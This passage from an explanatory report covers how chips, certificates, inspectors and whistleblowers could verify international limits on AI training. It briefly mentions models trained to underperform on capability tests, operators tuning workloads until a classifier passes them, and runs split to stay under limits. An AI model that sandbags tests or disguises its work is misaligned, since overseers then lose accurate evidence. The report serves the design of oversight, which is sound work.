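Inspectors need a transcript to tell whether a snapshot comes from a forbidden run, but the operator holds that transcript and inspectors may not test it for weeks. With Shavit's monthly inspections, the verifier would probably discover a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. By then, the operator could have copied the finished model elsewhere.

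The verifier could look for runs earlier by setting H to a fraction of the limit. In Shavit's example with 100,000 H100s, looking for runs at a tenth of the size would take about 600 inspections a year instead of 60. But a run at that stage is still lawful, so the verifier would only learn which run to watch.

The operator also has to cooperate. Shavit compares refusing to do so with refusing to cooperate in a financial audit, which counts as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues point to the same practice in nuclear inspections and suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. A computer could easily apply that rule, because it only has to check whether a matching transcript arrived by the deadline.

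*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how this could lead to a halt. A regulator would license each chip for a limited time or amount of compute, and renew the licence only if the chip's snapshots matched the operator's declared work. Chips would then stop if the operator failed to explain their snapshots, even if an honest operator had just lost a checkpoint or could not reproduce a result closely enough. A forbidden run could also continue until its current licences ran out.

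## Which rules still need a person to decide?

A complete and genuine transcript would give inspectors the data, the code, the amount of computation and the finished model. But if the agreement bans training for offensive military purposes, or models that are too dangerous to build, inspectors may still be unable to tell whether a run broke it.

In David Dalrymple's original plan for flexHEG chips, each chip would apply an agreed set of rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a machine to check them when the operator is trying to cheat.

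A rule may need a person to apply it if the record is missing a fact, the agreement doesn't define a term, or the rule calls for a value judgement, such as how much risk is acceptable. Better sensors can supply some of the missing facts and better drafting can define the terms, but a person still has to make the value judgements.

### Purpose

Shavit notes that the hardware is the same whatever a run is for, so any trace of the run's purpose must be in its code and data. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, but they can measure how enriched a sample is. No measurement of a model's weights shows what its owner plans to do with it.

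Sometimes harmful and harmless uses share even the same code and data. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips searching a computer system for security flaws, which looks identical whether the chips' owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie add that it would be hard to tell from a chip whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs.

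The main obstacle is missing information. Some of it does not exist during training, because an operator can change its plans once the model is finished. People can collect part of the rest. Ansari describes checks in which cloud companies ask who a customer is, who owns the business and what the computing is for. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers report each model's intended use, and that inspections, financial intelligence and whistleblowers could help distinguish military from civilian work.

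Some purposes also call for a value judgement. Aarne and Petrie consider an agreement that would allow AI weapons only for defence, and ask which strikes on an enemy's territory would still count as defensive. Two governments could disagree about this even if they agreed on every fact about the weapon.

An agreement can avoid part of the problem by regulating where a model runs. Under what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, the chips that trained a model would release it only in encrypted form, and only approved chips with the required safeguards could decrypt it. This could keep a civilian model out of a secret military data centre, but it would not reveal what customers of an approved data centre do with the model's answers.

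### Dangerous capability

A chip can test a model on a set of questions, calculate the score and stop training if the score is too high. Petrie and colleagues suggest building such tests into training at regular intervals. People still have to choose the questions and the maximum score.

They also have to decide how far to trust the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* separates three problems: testing the right model, keeping both sides' secrets during the test, and making sure the test measures what it should. Confidential computing could help with the first two. The third depends on a science of evaluation that was still in its early stages when the report appeared in 2024.

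A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but Petrie and colleagues regard preventing it as a very difficult open problem. Any test can only sample the model's behaviour, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

Rules about dangerous capability therefore face all three obstacles. We lack information about how the model would respond to untested prompts, "dangerous" needs a definition, and someone has to decide how much danger to accept. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires developers to test how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction and, if the results indicate an unmanageable risk, to reduce it before releasing the model widely. A chip could confirm the test score, but calling the risk unmanageable is a decision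 about what a society will tolerate. Baker and colleagues also warn that even perfect verification of a rule such as "the model scores below Y" does not show that the rule achieves its aim.

### Permitted data

Rules about data range from the easiest to automate, a list of approved datasets, to some of the hardest. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could record the hash of everything a model trains on, and that an agreement could require all of that data to come from known, audited collections. Once people have approved the collections, a machine only has to compare hashes. A list of banned files would work much less well, because changing one character in a file changes its hash.

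Most proposed data rules concern types of content, though. In Shavit's example, inspectors check whether the training text contains code for cyberattacks. The agreement would have to define such code in a way that covers textbooks, published research and the examples security companies use to train defensive tools. Aarne and Petrie suggest that ordinary chips could detect and block certain risky biological data, so that only controlled laboratories could train on it. A chip could look for known dangerous DNA sequences, but scientists would have to compile the list, and governments would have to decide whether the protection was worth the delay to medical research.

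Sometimes the chip can't tell whether a person or another model wrote the text, which affects the compute total. It then has to rely on an auditor's signature, as in the remedy for FLOP laundering.

### Which computations count as one run

Whether a law covers a model can depend on what counts as part of its training run. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers certain general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". A person has to decide which modifications are material.

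The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data for training, even the data they discard, and the compute used to train any older model whose weights they merge into the new one.

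The guidelines let developers leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations that do not improve the model
- experiments that help only because people learn from them
- training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an older one
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- recomputing activations to save memory

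These choices can determine whether a model is over the limit. In the invented example below, a developer distils a new model from an older teacher model and also trains it on private text the teacher generated. The table compares the Commission's total with the total from Petrie and Aarne's FLOP log, which counts all computation that influenced the result. Amounts are in 10^24 FLOP.

| Computation | Commission's total | FLOP log |
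|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6 | 6 |
| Recomputing activations | 0 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 |
| Generating private synthetic data, most of it discarded | 2 | 2 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **9** | **31** |

The Commission's method puts the model just below the European limit, while the total computed from the log is three times the limit. If the developer merged the teacher's weights into the new model, the Commission's total would rise from 9 to 29. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, it would fall to 7. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in the developer's estimate, so the true value behind a reported 9 could be anywhere from 6.3 to 11.7.

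Chips would need facts from outside the computation to apply the Commission's definition. When a model answers mathematics problems, the chip does the same work whether the developer only wants to know the score or will later train on the answers. Likewise, an experiment counts as a failure only once people have decided to discard its results. Much of the obstacle therefore comes from the definition, and negotiators could remove it by choosing a broader but simpler rule, such as counting everything in the FLOP log, though this would restrict many small models that learn from large ones.

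No such choice has general support yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only the initial training or also later improvements and the use of the finished model. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model). A job of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would therefore need approval if it produced a new model, but would be illegal if it improved an existing one.

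Sometimes the link between computations appears only after training. Petrie and colleagues describe a system made of several neural networks, each trained to handle some of users' questions. The networks exchange almost nothing during training, so a chip cannot tell whether it is training a complete model or one part of a larger system. Ten networks of 5 × 10^23 FLOP each would stay below a limit of 10^24 FLOP, though together they would use five times the limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest that regulators look for many similar runs at the same time. An official would still have to judge whether the runs were parts of one product or separate projects.

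The European Commission writes that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary", even with its definitions. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Exemptions

An exemption can depend on facts that have nothing to do with computing. SB 53 places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, not in its chips' records, but an accountant could supply the missing figure and sign it.

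Other exemptions depend on legal terms. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and risks from information that a model gives in substantially the same form as a public source. A court may need months to decide what counts as "lawful" or "substantially the same". The EU exempts some open-source models from certain duties. One condition is that the developer does not make money from the model. The European Commission still accepts paid support if buying it is optional.

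The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also has exceptions. The Commission normally applies it to models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech or play chess, while a smaller model can fall within it if it is unusually versatile. A chip could check the amount of compute, but the exceptions depend on whether a model shows "significant generality", which the Commission explains with examples rather than a formula.

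### Could the chips decide more?

Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about automation, and propose a research programme in which Guarantee Processors would log every operation, combine the logs from many chips and search them for policy-relevant patterns. The first checks would count linked chips and total FLOP. Later ones might detect whether the chips are running gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights) or reinforcement learning, how long a model's chains of thought are, and whether the developer has run evaluations properly. They estimate that the basic checks would take about four person-years, and that exploring the more sophisticated ones would take at least ten.

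Combined logs could settle cases that a single chip's log cannot. A chip that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning appears to be doing ordinary inference, but a log covering the whole cluster would show the attempts going to a scoring program and then to chips that change the weights. With a precise definition of reinforcement learning, a machine could plausibly recognise this sequence without a person's help.

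For less precise rules, one proposal is to review the logs with a language model run locally, either on the monitored chips or on separate secure hardware. The model could look for sophisticated attempts to disguise forbidden work, and running it locally would give the developer evidence that no secrets were leaving the site. The verifier could later update the model and have it reread old logs, so an operator could never be sure that a past deception would stay hidden.

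Rice's theorem limits one way of doing such checks. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no general procedure can examine every program and correctly decide whether it has the property.

No checker can always decide whether a program will ever print a forbidden text, because such a checker could also be used to decide whether other programs finish, which is impossible by a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. For any program P that does not itself print the text, we can build a new program that runs P and then prints the text. The new program prints the text only if P finishes, so a checker that could decide whether the text will be printed could also decide whether P finishes.

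The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program, and AI training uses a fairly narrow range of programs. Petrie and Aarne think it is unclear how much the theorem matters for AI chips, and their main reply is to log operations as they happen. A checker then doesn't have to predict which branch a program will take, because the log shows which one it took. The log of a finished run is finite, so a machine can search it for a defined sequence of operations.

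The reply works for questions about what happened during training, such as whether the developer used reinforcement learning. It does not help predict how the finished model will behave, because the log contains nothing about prompts nobody has tried. A chip that must block a forbidden step also needs an answer before the step runs, when the log covers only earlier work.

A rule that evaluations be "properly run" could be only partly automated. Chips could confirm that a test used the right weights, the agreed questions and the required number of attempts, and that those questions were not in the logged training data. But a good evaluation also requires a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance, for instance by giving it useful tools, and experts can disagree about whether a developer has tried hard enough.

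A language model might judge that as well as an expert. Rival governments would still have to agree on which model to use, what instructions to give it and whether to accept its verdict. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some agreements depend on every party being able to inspect the mechanism, but that operators who can study a classifier can keep changing a forbidden workload until it passes. If the reviewer wrongly flagged a secret but lawful project, the developer might want to prove the mistake without revealing the project. Petrie and Aarne suggest showing that a simpler, harmless job triggers the same error, but someone would have to decide whether that was convincing.

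The case for automating rules is therefore strong when they depend on facts about the training method, even complicated ones. It is weaker when they depend on purpose, because the relevant facts may lie outside the computer, or on acceptable risk, because a government has to choose its preferences before a machine can apply them.

### Judging first and checking a signature later

A chip can enforce a human decision without understanding the reasons for it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require a licence for large training runs, or a signature on each specific run. One way to do this would be:

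1. The operator submits the code, the data hashes, the planned amount of compute and a statement of purpose.
2. Officials examine the plan, ask questions and decide whether to allow it.
3. If they approve, they issue a certificate with a hash of the plan, any limits and an expiry date, and sign it with a secret key.
4. The Guarantee Processor hashes the code and data it has received and compares the result with the certificate. It also checks the date, and uses the authority's public key to check the signature.
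5. The chip starts only if everything matches, and stops when the run reaches a limit or the certificate expires.

Only step 2 requires judgement. Steps 4 and 5 are automatic. They need only the chip's local record and the certificate, unless the rule limits total compute, in which case they also need counts from the other chips. A certificate is therefore an effective way round the locality problem, because one short message can give every chip in the run a conclusion about purpose, ownership or an exemption. However, the chip would also accept a mistaken or corrupt approval.

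Several authorities could share the decision. Petrie and Aarne describe a program that accepts an update to the chips' rules once it has valid signatures from enough different authorised parties. If three of five governments had to sign, any three could approve an update and any three could block it. If all five had to sign, each would have a veto.

Certificates can also cover routine work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models and common simulations as "safe", so chips would always run them. Most chips that serve customers might then need no other licence. But the researchers warn against permanent approvals, because people may discover how to misuse a model long after its release.

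A numerical threshold also requires these judgements, but people make them in advance, when they set the number. Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10^24 FLOP although, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. They chose a low figure because they think setting the limit too high is much worse than setting it too low. Two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the rule would forbid training equally capable models in the same way. Scher and colleagues accept losing some useful AI to avoid a catastrophe. Someone who thought the catastrophe less likely could reasonably choose a higher number.

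Chips can apply that number consistently because they don't repeat the reasoning behind it. A bare limit on compute applies equally to a chess program and a cyberweapon. The judgement behind the limit also goes out of date, because better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses such limits because it considers the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped for its ideal approach. That approach would restrict dangerous development through international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.

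### How proposed agreements divide the work

Aarne and Petrie compare two types of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, chips provide evidence about their work, and governments decide whether someone has broken the rules and how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, and governments can change the rules only if all or most of them sign the change.

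The ruleset version requires much more advanced technology. To enforce everything locally, a chip would need a program that could determine from technical information whether any computation was dangerous. Aarne and Petrie accept that this may not be possible for some time. They suggest a compromise in which chips block a few clearly defined types of training, while governments share verified test results for other powerful models and assess them case by case.

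They also think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than a ruleset. If one country broke such an agreement, the others could respond at once. Under a ruleset, a country that had secretly found a way around the controls could refuse to sign any change, leaving its rivals bound by rules it no longer obeyed. A ruleset would be better if a brief violation could do irreversible damage before other countries could react, but they did not consider this very plausible in 2025.

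Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, officials judge only the training runs between its two thresholds, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Enforcement of that ban relies on laws, interviews and whistleblowers, and chips have almost no part in it. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want chips that can distinguish training from inference by themselves, because this finer control would allow chips to be used more for safe applications, with fewer inspections. But they would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access.

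Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These human layers need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They are also the most likely to reveal the purpose of a training run, because an engineer may know why the company is training the model. For mechanisms that can also shut chips down, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action.

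Proposals generally rely more on people than on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 survey shows how many of eight proposals include each type of measure.

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 |
| Checks built into the chips | 4 |
| Approval by an authority before training | 4 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 4 |
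| Licences enforced by the chips' firmware | 3 |
| Identity checks on customers of computing companies | 2 |

All four proposals with checks built into the chips also have on-site inspectors, so none of them relies on chips alone.

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. These include compute meters on chips, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware. Customer identity checks need much less development. An agreement that came into force soon would therefore have to use inspectors even for some things that chips may later be able to measure, such as how much compute a run has used.
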